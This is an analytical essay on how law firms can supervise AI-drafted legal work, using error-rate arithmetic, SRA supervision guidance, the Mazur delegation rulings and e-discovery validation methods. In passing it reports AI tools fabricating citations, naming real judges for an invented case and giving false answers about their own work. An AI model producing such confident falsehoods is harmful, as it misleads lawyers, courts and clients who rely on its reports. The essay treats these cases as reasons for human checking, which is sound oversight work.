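Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Researchers could measure it in lawyers by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many the lawyers find. To test software, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022 and put false citations, altered quotations and misstated rulings into half of them. A firm could give the same excerpts to its associates.

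Williams explains that researchers have spent decades measuring this kind of reliance in cockpits, control rooms and clinics by recording how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool. A recent synthesis covers more than 50 studies of how appropriately people rely on generative AI.

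The method would work well in law, but a firm could not infer how its own lawyers perform from catch rates measured in cockpits or clinics. Williams notes that a lawyer can examine the output before relying on it, which a pilot often can't do. That should help lawyers catch more errors. But lawyers may get less feedback than doctors, who may see a patient again after accepting a wrong diagnosis. A lawyer who approves a faulty summary may never hear of it, and so has less chance to learn when to distrust the tool.

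The closest legal experiments tested members of the public. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. In a third, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so recognising AI text may not be enough to make people wary of it. None of the experiments measured how often people missed errors, and willingness to act on the AI's advice would be reasonable if the advice was good.

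*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts that Reddit users wrote about using AI for legal problems. Only a minority described checking the advice, for example by asking several models the same question. Others may have checked without mentioning it, and Reddit users are not a random sample of clients. Even so, both studies suggest that a firm with an overnight website assistant should not count on the tenant to notice a wrong deadline.

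Evidence about lawyers themselves is mostly opinion. In late 2025, Positive Group, a behavioural consultancy, worked with academic and other researchers to interview 16 senior leaders at commercial law firms. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reported their conclusion that dependence on machines was impairing professional judgement, particularly among juniors doing routine work. The interviews show that these leaders are worried, but they didn't measure how many errors juniors miss. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, written for litigators, argues that ordinary proofreading is badly suited to AI errors and that lawyers must learn a different skill. This fits the court cases, in which experienced lawyers read or skimmed false citations and approved them, but those cases include only reviews that failed.

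Any average catch rate will hide large differences between kinds of error. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a fake case or a misquotation, from errors of omission, such as a missed controlling precedent. A reviewer can check a citation or quotation against its source, but she has to redo the work to find a missing precedent or break clause. One New York judge has called the failure to follow controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

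### What a good reviewer lets through

Even a high catch rate can leave a substantial risk in a long document. Suppose that a brief contains 40 citations, that each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones. These figures are illustrative. The chance that a particular citation is wrong and gets past her is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is:

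**1 − (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ**

Suppose 5% of the citations an AI tool produces are wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors. A brief with 40 citations would then have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) of going to court with at least one bad citation.

| What changes | Chance that at least one error survives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
| The error rate is 1.23%, the lowest that Liu and colleagues found | 5% |
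| The error rate is 6.57%, as they found for GPT-5.1 | 23% |
| The reviewer tires and catches only 70% of errors in the last 20 citations | 33% |
| A second reviewer independently catches 90% of what the first missed | 2% |
| One reviewer catches 99.5% of errors | 1% |

The calculation assumes that each error, and each failure to notice one, is independent of the others. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a point of law may support it with several bad citations. Suppose 100 briefs contain 4,000 citations and 200 errors, of which the reviewer misses 20. If the errors are independent, the missed ones will be spread over about 18 briefs. If all 200 errors are in ten briefs, with 20 in each, the missed ones will be in about nine, so fewer clients will be affected but each affected brief will contain more missed errors on average.

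Clustered errors can also help a reviewer, since several fake cases in one brief should make her suspicious of the rest. Clustered misses are more dangerous, because a reviewer who always checks that a case exists but never reads it will miss nearly every real case cited for the wrong point. A second reviewer with the same habit would miss them too, so the 2% in the table holds only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

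The formula also covers only the citations in the brief, not the cases it should have cited.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Checking AI output closely enough to catch 99.5% of errors may take up most of the time that AI saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any gain in efficiency from AI correspondingly increases the need to check its output by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. He reasons that AI systems have no reliable connection to reality and don't show how they reach their answers, while lawyers have overriding duties of honesty to clients and courts. He presents the argument as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025).

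Replying to Yuvaraj, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues that lawyers have always verified juniors' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from nothing. It objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long verification takes, and adds that many litigators already cite cases they haven't read. A reader objected in the comments that ordinary research leads to real cases, whereas a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a fake one before concluding that it doesn't exist. The reader also thought that much of the burden is finding what the AI left out.

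The timings from the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues partly support the critic. Students using Vincent AI finished five of six assignments faster, and their work contained about as many fabrications as work done without AI. But the students had no client to answer to, and the trial did not require them to meet the standard a court expects. Students using o1-preview also saved time, but their work contained more fabrications, so part of their saving may have come from checking too little.

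How much time AI saves a lawyer depends on what she has to check and what she would have done anyway. Suppose AI saves her four hours in drafting a brief with 40 citations. If confirming that each case exists takes a minute, she spends 40 minutes and keeps most of the saving. If reading each case closely enough to confirm that it supports her argument takes 15 minutes, she spends ten hours. But she would also have had to read cases she found herself, so using AI adds only part of those ten hours. The added time goes to reading cases that turn out to be fake or useless and searching for any that the tool missed.

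Yuvaraj's argument is more convincing for summaries, where a full check means reading the original. Williams lists a lawyer's options when checking takes this much work: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts it handles reliably, check everything, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk. With 4,000 leases, a lawyer might have the tool extract the rent and end date, which can be quickly compared with the source page, and have people look for unusual break clauses.

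### Aids to review

Vendors say that better tools will make checking faster. Clio, which now sells Vincent AI, claims in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* that links to verified sources let lawyers review the authority behind a statement "often in seconds per claim", but it gives no data for this. A lawyer can confirm in a few seconds that a case exists, but usually needs longer to find out what it decided. Clio also accepts that having the tool search a database first shifts the risk from invented authorities to real ones that the tool describes wrongly. The links therefore help most with invented authorities, which are the errors such tools make least often.

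Another kind of aid keeps the reviewer's attention on the original document. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students AI summaries of legal complaints, the complaints themselves with passages highlighted by AI, or no AI help. The experiment studied efficiency, not catching errors. But highlighting has an advantage over summaries for supervision, because the passages the AI did not select remain on the page, where a reader may notice them.

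A firm could also ask a second AI model to review the work of the first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 study, tested language models as both candidates and examiners on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The human examiners found "cardinal errors" in the models' answers. Factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40%. The examiners worried that the fluent writing could fool inexperienced lawyers. A second model with the same weaknesses in legal reasoning would be a poor check on the first, and newer models would need to be tested separately.

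Checking citations is a narrower job, and software is better at it. Liu and colleagues let AI agents search legal databases and the web for errors they had planted in the excerpts. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary work, where errors are likely to be rarer than in this test, which had them planted in half of the excerpts.

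The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings. It was weakest on page references, where it caught 52.8% of the errors. Page numbers for many cases are available only in subscription databases. The agent also wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that were missing from the main free database. It sometimes ran out of its allotted steps, even though the excerpts typically contained only two citations each. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. However, the agent also found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

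Whether a checker like this reduces risk depends on how the human reviewer uses it. In the example of 40 citations, suppose the checker catches 84.4% of the errors. If the lawyer still examines every citation and independently catches 90% of the errors it misses, the chance that at least one error survives falls from 18% without the checker to about 3%. If she examines only the flagged citations and recognises 90% of the real errors among them, the chance rises to about 38%.

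## Supervising AI as a junior colleague is supervised

Lawyers already rely on work by trainees and paralegals that they don't have time to check in full. They decide how much of it to read based on the risk of the task and the record of the person doing it. In *Ayinde*, the High Court compared a lawyer's duty to check AI research to her responsibility when she relies on the work of a trainee or pupil barrister, or on an internet search. DLA Piper's *Should an AI system be treated like a trainee lawyer or paralegal?* (2025) finds the search comparison too crude for current systems and prefers the trainee comparison.

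### What the SRA expects of supervisors

Legal Futures reported that the SRA's guidance on supervising people grew from nine pages to 24 when the regulator rewrote it in June 2026. The SRA lets firms set their own arrangements according to risk, starting with the harm that bad work could do. A client facing deportation or prison may have little chance of putting a mistake right afterwards. A firm should also consider how much judgement the task takes, whether the client is vulnerable, and whether the law restricts who may do the work. It should consider the junior's experience and workload, what other help is available, and how much time the supervisor has left after her own cases.

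These factors also determine how many people one supervisor can oversee, which the SRA calls the span of supervision. The SRA sets no maximum, but warns that when the span is too wide, supervision becomes infrequent and reactive, or relies too heavily on formal processes. It gives the example of a solicitor who sees the work of ten paralegals only every few months, and rejects the arrangement without identifying any mistake by the paralegals. Revell and Devin (2026), in *SRA’s New Supervision Guidance Following Mazur*, warn that even a highly experienced lawyer with too many files or supervisees may struggle to show adequate oversight.

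The SRA may expect a supervisor to have some awareness of every high-risk file, but that doesn't require reading every page. A sample of low-risk work has to include files the junior did not bring to the supervisor. Juniors ask about the problems they notice, so a supervisor who sees only those files will miss the mistakes the juniors didn't notice.

The SRA's fictional case of the outdated lease template shows how this happens. The partner looked at the paralegals' current work only when one of them asked about something tricky. The paralegals didn't know they had to read the leases as well as fill in the template, so they never asked about the changed terms. Even if the partner answered every question correctly, the letters stayed wrong for more than five years. Comparing one recent letter with its lease would probably have exposed the problem, because all the advice came from the same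 template.

In the SRA's claims-team case, a supervisor who checked only one file could have missed the problem. All 12 paralegals had the same process map, but some took account of what defendants told them and others ignored it, so a careful paralegal's file would have shown nothing wrong. The firm now picks live files at random from each paralegal every month, which deals with this variation.

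The supervisor must also decide when to review the work. She may need to see only the final draft of a letter of advice, but in a complex case she needs to see how the work is developing. She checks whether it is accurate and meets the client's needs, whether the junior followed the firm's policies, and whether the file is in order. The SRA also expects her to talk to the junior directly rather than rely only on reading documents, even when both work in the same office.

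Firms can delegate routine work through a written process if staff pass non-standard issues to a supervisor. In the SRA's example of a personal injury firm, unlicensed staff may draft the letter instructing a medical expert and summarise the expert's report. The solicitor decides whether the report is adequate and whether it supports the claim. She also monitors complaints, settlements, case lengths and audit scores, and adjusts the audits when the team's experience or workload changes.

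Firms should keep evidence of their supervision arrangements and decide how supervisors will record file reviews and share the lessons. One suggestion is that a supervisor who corrects a draft in tracked changes should explain each change, so that the junior learns the reasons as well as the corrected wording.

### *Mazur* and the limits of delegation

For about six months, many firms did not know whether they could lawfully delegate some litigation work. The dispute began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. According to Taylor Wessing's *who can do what in litigation* (2026), a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers, issued the claim online, and its employee Peter Middleton, who had no practising certificate, signed the particulars. Mazur and Stuart objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully, which can be a crime and a contempt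 of court.

On 16 September 2025 the High Court agreed with them, holding that an unlicensed employee could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it himself, even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm this caused among firms whose routine delegation might now be an offence.

In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), decided on 31 March, the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Its decision depended on the meaning of the statutory phrases "conduct of litigation" and "carry on". The judges held that the conduct of litigation means the tasks, such as issuing a claim or serving a document, and that carrying it on means directing and controlling those tasks and taking responsibility for them. A paralegal who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf therefore performs the task, while the solicitor carries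 on the litigation. Solicitors had delegated in this way since Victorian times, and the judges found no sign that Parliament meant to stop them in 2007.

The test is proper direction, management, supervision and control by the authorised person. The court left the details to regulators, but said regular meetings and checking a sample of the work may be enough for routine work. The Law Society had argued for prior approval of the documents in each case, except for simple claims under rigorous controls, an exception the SRA had proposed. The court held that the Act does not require that degree of prior approval.

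But a solicitor's name on the file isn't enough. Lady Justice Andrews said the question is whether the unlicensed person is "in truth" acting for the authorised one. In *Mazur*, Middleton's supervisor gave evidence that he regularly discussed individual cases with Middleton and met him face to face every month. The SRA may now take action where an unlicensed person in practice decides strategy or deals with the court as if responsible for the case.

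Most of the work lawyers currently give to AI falls outside this dispute. The court listed tasks that are unlikely to count as conducting litigation, including work before a claim begins, legal advice about proceedings, letters to the other side and gathering evidence. A solicitor who has AI write a research memo therefore doesn't need to rely on *Mazur* for that to be lawful, though her ordinary duty to supervise client work still applies. The difficult cases are those where software issues a claim or serves a document.

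### Whether a solicitor can delegate to software

Before the appeal, the Law Society called the use of AI to make key litigation decisions an unresolved question, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*. The Law Society withdrew its practice note after the appeal, but the judgment concerned delegation to people and did not resolve the question about AI.

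The appeal judges' reasoning gives some support to delegation. If carrying on litigation means directing it and taking responsibility for it, it should matter less who or what performs each step. A solicitor who approves a claim form seems to have as much control over its filing when software files it as when a clerk does.

Philip Young founded Garfield.AI, an SRA-authorised firm whose software helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Before the appeal, he made a different argument in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, that software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a solicitor checks every document before it goes out. The first point may show that the software commits no offence, but only the checking shows that a solicitor is conducting the litigation. A firm that stopped checking could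 not rely on the first point instead.

The case against treating software like a paralegal starts from the same judgment, in which the judges relied on a long, regulated practice of delegating to people, who act "for and on behalf of" the solicitor. DLA Piper would treat AI as a lawyer's subordinate when deciding whether its output is privileged (protected from disclosure to an opponent). But it urges caution until there is a test case, because juniors are legal persons and AI is not. Unlike software, a paralegal can refuse an improper instruction and can be prosecuted for conducting litigation unlawfully.

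EDRM's *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (2026) objects specifically to delegating legal judgement. It argues that having to live with a decision sharpens a lawyer's thinking, and that AI has "no stake in the outcome". This is a good reason for the solicitor to decide whether a medical report supports the claim, as she does in the SRA's example even though her staff are human. The argument is weaker against letting software summarise the report, since she still makes the decision.

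Someone may still be liable if control breaks down. If an unlicensed employee runs an AI agent that issues claims, and no solicitor directs the process, the employee could be the one carrying on the litigation. Calling the agent a tool would make the employee's position worse, because a court could attribute the work to no one else.

A solicitor can probably let software perform a step in litigation if she has approved it. It is much less certain that she could rely on regular meetings and sampling, as she can with a paralegal doing routine work. The court accepted that lighter supervision for people, and she cannot meet with software in the same sense. Until a court or the SRA addresses the point, a solicitor who lets software issue claims she hasn't seen takes a legal risk that she would avoid if she sampled a trusted paralegal's claims.

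### Applying the model to a research memo

A research memo raises no licensing question, so it is a simpler test of the comparison with a junior. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Patron describes a trainee who gives a partner an AI-drafted note on limitation, the deadline for bringing a claim. The note cites six real authorities correctly. The partner checks the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and approves the note.

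Suppose the note concludes that the client is too late to sue for breach of contract because more than six years have passed. Six years is the usual limit in England and Wales, but the client signed this contract as a deed, for which the limit is generally twelve. The advice is wrong even if all six cases describe the six-year rule correctly.

The partner supervises the trainee's work, including the part the AI drafted. The partner remains responsible for the note even if the trainee checks it first.

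The supervisor has to know enough about limitation to ask whether the contract was a deed. A partner from another field might be excellent at checking citations but never think to ask this. The supervisor also needs to know what the trainee gave the tool. If the trainee pasted in the client's email but not the contract, the tool never had the signature page.

The supervisor could ask an experienced trainee to "look at limitation" and expect them to open the file. With AI, the supervisor or the trainee has to spell out more of the task by attaching the contract, giving the relevant dates and asking which missing facts could change the answer. The firm could put these steps in a standard process for notes it often needs.

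**What monitoring and escalation are needed?** The trainee should tell her that they used AI. The firm could also require a lawyer who knows limitation law to review any note that says a claim is too late, even if nobody doubts it, because that conclusion could end the client's case.

Patron suggests deciding how much to review AI work by the consequences of an error. Routine letters and chronologies need the least review, and research that decides whether to bring a claim needs the most. This note is among the more serious work, so the partner should look at the contract and the main authority, and try to argue that the client is still in time. She should also ask the trainee which facts would change the answer, which will probably show her quickly if they haven't read the contract.

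The file should record which tool the team used, the prompt and documents they gave it, and what the partner checked. If she finds a mistake in the tool's answer to a limitation question, she needs the authority to stop the team using it for such questions until someone has rechecked its recent notes.

The firm may also need a record of why it chose the tool. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), Dimitrova predicts that the SRA will ask for those reasons and for the risks the firm identified before buying. She considers checking outputs a reactive form of control. She is right that a firm can't reconstruct its reasons convincingly after a complaint, but she undervalues checking, which takes up a good part of the SRA's guidance on supervising people. The partner would not have learned that this client had signed a deed just because the firm had chosen its tool sensibly.

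### How far AI resembles a junior

Nearly all of this would be good supervision even if the trainee had written every word. Clear instructions help both people and software, and the partner reads more when a mistake would be expensive, whoever wrote the note.

A partner reads almost everything a new trainee writes, then checks less as the trainee's work proves reliable. A firm can supervise an AI tool the same way by checking every limitation note at first, recording the results, and checking fewer notes if the results are good. Those results justify less checking of limitation notes only, because they are little evidence of how well the tool summarises leases.

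The comparison is weaker where supervisors depend on things people do without being asked, such as sounding unsure or remembering last week's correction.

#### Doubt that doesn't show

Patron, too, observes that AI drafts lack the signs of doubt that supervisors look for in a junior's work. Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey* adds that a tool may not consider every page of a large bundle and probably won't report this unless asked. Both are practitioners' observations without measured rates, but they fit the result in *UK*, where Google's AI mode named real judges for an invented case.

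Human juniors can be confidently wrong too. The paralegals with the lease template expressed no doubt because they had none. The SRA's remedy was for the supervisor to look at work they had not raised with her. This also works for AI, and a supervisor should apply it to everything an AI system produces.

A user can also ask the tool to list its assumptions, or ask it the same question twice in different words and investigate any disagreement. Agreement would prove little, since a model can repeat its mistake. The supervisor also cannot question the tool as she would a trainee, because its answer may be false too, as ChatGPT's was in *MS*. She has to question the trainee instead and check the answers against the sources.

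#### Corrections that don't last

A partner who explains the rule on deeds to a trainee expects not to have to explain it again. Correcting a chatbot usually affects only later answers in the same conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text the model receives but doesn't ordinarily change the model itself. Some products save notes for later conversations, though a note in one user's account may not help a colleague.

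The firm can make the correction last by adding it to the tool's standing instructions or to a checklist that everyone uses. It should then rerun the old limitation question to see whether the change works. In one respect this is easier than training people, because one edit can reach the whole firm, whereas the claims firm had to retrain 12 paralegals. But an instruction that later becomes wrong will also reach everyone, as the outdated lease template did, so somebody has to be responsible for keeping the instructions current.

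#### A different model on Monday

Trainees change gradually, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 invented citations at more than five times the rate of an earlier version of GPT-4o. A firm that had relaxed its checks because of the earlier model's results would have been relying on an outdated record. A legal product that searches a database might vary less.

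Human teams also change, and the solicitor in the SRA's personal injury example adjusts her audits when people join or leave, even though the work stays low-risk. A firm can treat a new model like a new member of staff and return to fuller checks until the model has its own track record. The firm needs to know when the model changes, so it should ask for a notice clause in its contract with the vendor. It should also keep some old questions with known answers and rerun them periodically, in case the vendor doesn't give notice.

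#### Good at hard work, poor at easy work

A partner impressed by a trainee's analysis may stop checking the small details, because someone who can analyse a difficult judgment can usually copy its page number correctly. Doing the same with AI can be a mistake. The GPT-5 citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested was much better at catching misstated rulings than wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to subscription databases. A trainee without that access would probably have said so.

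AI performance is partly predictable. In the 2025 Vals AI test, legal research tools scored lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, which a supervisor would also expect a junior to find harder. She can therefore rely partly on her ordinary sense of difficulty when deciding what to check. But dates, names, sums and page numbers need their own check even when the analysis is good. A trainee who has the sources can do this quickly.

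#### More work than anyone can read

In a Channel 4 documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. According to Legal Futures, the trainee took four hours and Garfield took less than ten minutes. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's because they included more information. She thought Garfield's would leave the judge with "quite a few questions". One televised claim is not a reliable test of quality, but the difference in speed is large enough to affect supervision.

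Suppose a supervisor needs 20 minutes to review such a claim, and can therefore review 24 in an eight-hour day. A trainee who spends four hours on each claim produces two a day, so the supervisor could in theory keep up with 12 trainees. A single copy of software that takes ten minutes per claim would produce 48 in the same day, twice as many as she can review.

For high-risk work, the SRA would expect the firm to pay for more supervision. Young told Legal Futures that he would recruit more solicitors if Garfield produced more documents than he could look at. For letters sent before a claim begins, he planned to add automated checks to human oversight. A firm that can't hire more reviewers can hold each document until someone has reviewed it. This loses some of the tool's speed, but the supervisor still receives a draft in minutes instead of half a day.

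Speed is the most serious of these problems for the junior-colleague model because fixing the others also takes a supervisor's time. She can treat every answer as work whose problems have not been flagged, return to full checks after an update and check the small facts separately only if the volume is low enough. She can usually do this for a memo on which a client's claim depends, but supervising the tool like a trainee across 4,000 lease summaries would mean reading far more than she has time for. She would need another way to decide which summaries to trust.

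### Juniors who check instead of drafting

This model of supervision also depends on supervisors who learned the work by doing it. The partner who remembers to ask about deeds may have learned to do so by getting the point wrong in a draft. If trainees mostly check AI notes, they may become partners with less practice at building an argument from the file.

Checking is a skill that some people may find harder than drafting. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) describes a study of 523 early-career professionals at the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in the United States. The researchers had an AI agent work alone on tasks modelled on client work, then measured how each person did with the same agent. Just over half produced better work than the agent alone, about a quarter roughly matched it, and 24.1% did worse.

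The people in this last group challenged what the AI gave them, but often over irrelevant points or in ways that steered it in the wrong direction. On the researchers' measures of critical thinking, subject knowledge and AI literacy, they matched the people who had improved on the agent's work. Those who did best framed the problem, applied relevant knowledge and refined the output over several rounds.

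The participants were not lawyers. The researchers also sorted them by their results, so luck may have put some people in the lowest group. Even so, a partner should not assume that a trainee's review has made an AI memo safer. The partner may need to see the trainee's changes as well as the finished version.

The study did not test whether years of checking make someone a worse lawyer. In the Minnesota trial, law students who first used AI later wrote better memos without it, which is somewhat reassuring, but the trial covered a single sitting. Neither study compared trainees who had spent two years drafting with those who had spent two years checking.

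Firms may find it hard to keep giving trainees practice at drafting because clients have little reason to pay for it. In the television test, the trainee's work cost £1,080 including tax and Garfield's cost £120. The builder said he would choose the AI. A firm that wants trainees to keep drafting such claims may have to charge less for their time or treat part of it as a training cost.

AI drafting can also make trainees harder to assess. Trainees on the older Legal Practice Course route qualify partly because their firm certifies them as competent based on their work. If AI drafted most of that work, it is weaker evidence of what they can do. Candidates on the newer route sit a separate competence exam, so the firm's judgement carries less weight, but they still need worthwhile experience.

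Supervisors can preserve some of trainees' practice without banning AI. A trainee could write their own short answer to the limitation question before opening the tool, then explain any difference between their answer and the tool's. The partner could sometimes give them an AI note containing a mistake she has already found, to see whether they find it too. When she corrects their work, she can explain why, as the SRA suggests for tracked changes. Some firms already use a checklist to confirm that trainees have covered key experiences. They could include a research note written without AI on that checklist.

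## Methods from other delegated technical work

A lawyer can supervise AI like a trainee only while there is time to read a reasonable share of its output. Lawyers and other professionals have already had to rely on work they could not fully redo. Litigators sorting millions of emails test a sample of the output, firms that outsource work abroad investigate the supplier, auditors question how an expert reached an opinion, and engineers have to direct the work from the start.

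### Validation in electronic document review

In a large lawsuit, each side must usually give the other the relevant documents it holds. A company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review. A lawyer marks a small set of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those decisions to classify the rest (Bauer, 2018). Nobody reads most of what the software discards, but the lawyers are still responsible for the result. In US federal courts, one of them signs the response to the other side's request, which certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry.

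Validation tests how well the review worked. Its main measure is recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the review found:

**recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + relevant documents missed)**

Lawyers have to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. They use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count how many are relevant.

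Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. The software selects 1,000, of which 700 prove relevant, and discards 99,000. The lawyers read 300 of the discarded documents and find one that is relevant. At that rate, the discarded pile holds about 330 relevant documents, so recall is about 700 ÷ 1,030, or 68%. The review has missed nearly a third of the relevant documents, even though the elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is only one in 300.

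The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the sample. If the lawyers had found two relevant documents in it, estimated recall would have dropped to 51%, and with none it would have been 100%. Tradennick and Pickens warn that proving adequate recall is especially difficult when relevant documents are rare.

Judges accepted the technology fairly early. A federal magistrate judge in New York approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and the High Court in London did so in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* in 2016. Later arguments have mostly been about how to test it and how much to tell the other side.

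In January 2018 Maura Grossman, a special master in a price-fixing case against chicken producers, set out one of the best-known protocols. Under the order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), a side that used the software would draw a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 it had marked relevant, 500 its human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 the software had set aside. An expert on the subject would read the sample without knowing the earlier decisions. Recall of about 70% to 80% would be consistent with an adequate review but would not prove it, because the number and importance of the missed documents also mattered. If the parties could not agree about recall or validation, they had to take the dispute to Grossman and could ask the court to review her decision.

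According to eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025), lawyers have often cited the protocol as a model for antitrust and other complex cases. In a peanut antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) bound every party, including any that joined later, and called for quality control within the review.

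Courts and opponents have also questioned how parties use these methods. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey resolved a dispute involving the drug company Teva that centered on an agreement to cooperate over any such software before using it to narrow the documents for review. A judge may also find one side's method unreasonable without letting the other side choose the replacement. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) describe continuing disputes over whether a party must reveal its test documents, including the irrelevant ones, and its decisions about them. An opponent needs this record of the validation to check the recall figure.

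Tests of software have also led courts to scrutinize human review more closely. Bauer writes that courts used to assume that lawyers reviewing documents by hand were accurate, and intervened only if the other side showed a deficiency. By 2018, at least one court had proposed statistical validation of manual review too. A firm that tests its AI summaries could also test summaries by paralegals for a fair comparison.

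A firm can apply the elusion test directly when a tool searches contracts for a particular clause. Suppose the tool searches 2,000 contracts for change-of-control clauses, which may let the other party end the contract if someone buys the company. It flags 150, and lawyers confirm 120 of them. The lawyers then read a random sample of 300 of the 1,850 unflagged contracts and find three with the clause. From this they can estimate that the tool missed about 18 or 19 contracts and that its recall was 87%, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 72%.

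Recall of 70% to 80% might satisfy a court in a document dispute, where the cost of searching has to stay proportionate. It would be unacceptable to a buyer relying on its lawyers' list of which customers could leave. Lawyers who borrow the method therefore have to set their own standard for recall.

### What a clean sample of summaries proves

A written summary can be wrong in more ways than a decision to mark a document relevant. Before sampling, the firm has to decide which errors make a summary faulty, such as a wrong date, a missing break clause or any error that would change the advice. A reviewer then compares each sampled summary with its contract.

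If the tool gets a share *p* of summaries wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

The table applies the formula to 2,000 AI contract summaries.

| Summaries checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Faulty summaries this would mean in 2,000 |
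|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 |

Suppose a lawyer checks 60 of 2,000 summaries and finds no errors. If the error rate were above 4.9%, a sample of that size would be free of errors less than one time in 20. That rate puts the upper limit at about 97 faulty summaries, though there may be none. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of the maximum error rate. Both calculations assume an unlimited supply of summaries. Because there are only 2,000, the exact limits are slightly lower, at about 95 faulty summaries for a sample of 60 and 18 for a sample of 300.

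The ABA's contract example lets a lawyer rely on a tested subset but doesn't specify a sample size. The lawyer could work one out by first deciding how many faulty summaries the client could tolerate. If the limit is ten in 2,000, she needs to check about 600 summaries and find no faulty ones.

The calculation assumes that she chose the sample at random, since 60 short contracts from the top of the folder would reveal little about the long ones. It also assumes that the same model and instructions produced all 2,000 summaries, and that she fixed the sample size in advance instead of continuing until the results looked good. If she finds an error, changes the prompt and runs the tool again, she needs a new sample.

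The formula also holds only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If she catches only 70% of them, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of about 7%, or 139 faulty summaries. A single error in the sample raises the limit to about 7.7%, or roughly 150 summaries.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group of contracts. If 40 of the 2,000 contracts are poor scans, and the tool gets half of them wrong but everything else right, the overall error rate is only 1%, and a random sample of 60 would contain no errors more than half the time. The remedy is to treat the scans as a separate group and sample them heavily, or to read all 40.

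A single ruinous clause is even harder to find by sampling. If one of the 2,000 summaries omits the clause that lets the target's largest customer leave, a sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including that contract, and a sample of 300 has a 15% chance. For a 95% chance, a lawyer would have to read 1,900. Lawyers should therefore pick out the most valuable contracts before sampling and read those in full.

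The record should include the tool's version, how the firm chose the sample, what each reviewer found, and whether the firm decided to accept or redo the summaries. Another lawyer could use those details to repeat the test after an update, which she could not do from a note that "QC found no issues."

### Outsourcing and checks on the provider

Firms also delegate work to other companies. The ABA's *Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) allows this for legal and non-legal support, provided the lawyer remains ultimately responsible for giving the client competent service. Examples in Spahn's summary of the opinion include a local photocopy shop, a document management company and lawyers overseas. The lawyer's duties under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 extend to the people doing the work.

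Distance and time differences make overseas work harder to supervise. According to the Oregon State Bar, the opinion therefore suggests reference checks and background investigations of a foreign firm's principals and employees. The ABA committee also suggested asking how a provider disposes of its rubbish and, in some cases, visiting in person. If the provider will see confidential information, the lawyer may also need the client's informed consent. The committee later extended its questions about hiring and security to AI providers.

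All these checks happen before the provider starts the job. A reference from another firm concerns that firm's documents, and a security review concerns who has access to the contracts, not whether anyone has read them correctly. The opinion deals with this by keeping the lawyer responsible for competence and supervision after the work begins, but it doesn't include a way to test a particular contract summary.

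The gap is wider with AI, because the vendor's staff will probably never see the client's contracts. A lawyer would do better to ask which model the product uses, when it changes, where client data goes and whether the vendor trains models on it. Results from a test on similar contracts would also help, though she should repeat part of the test herself.

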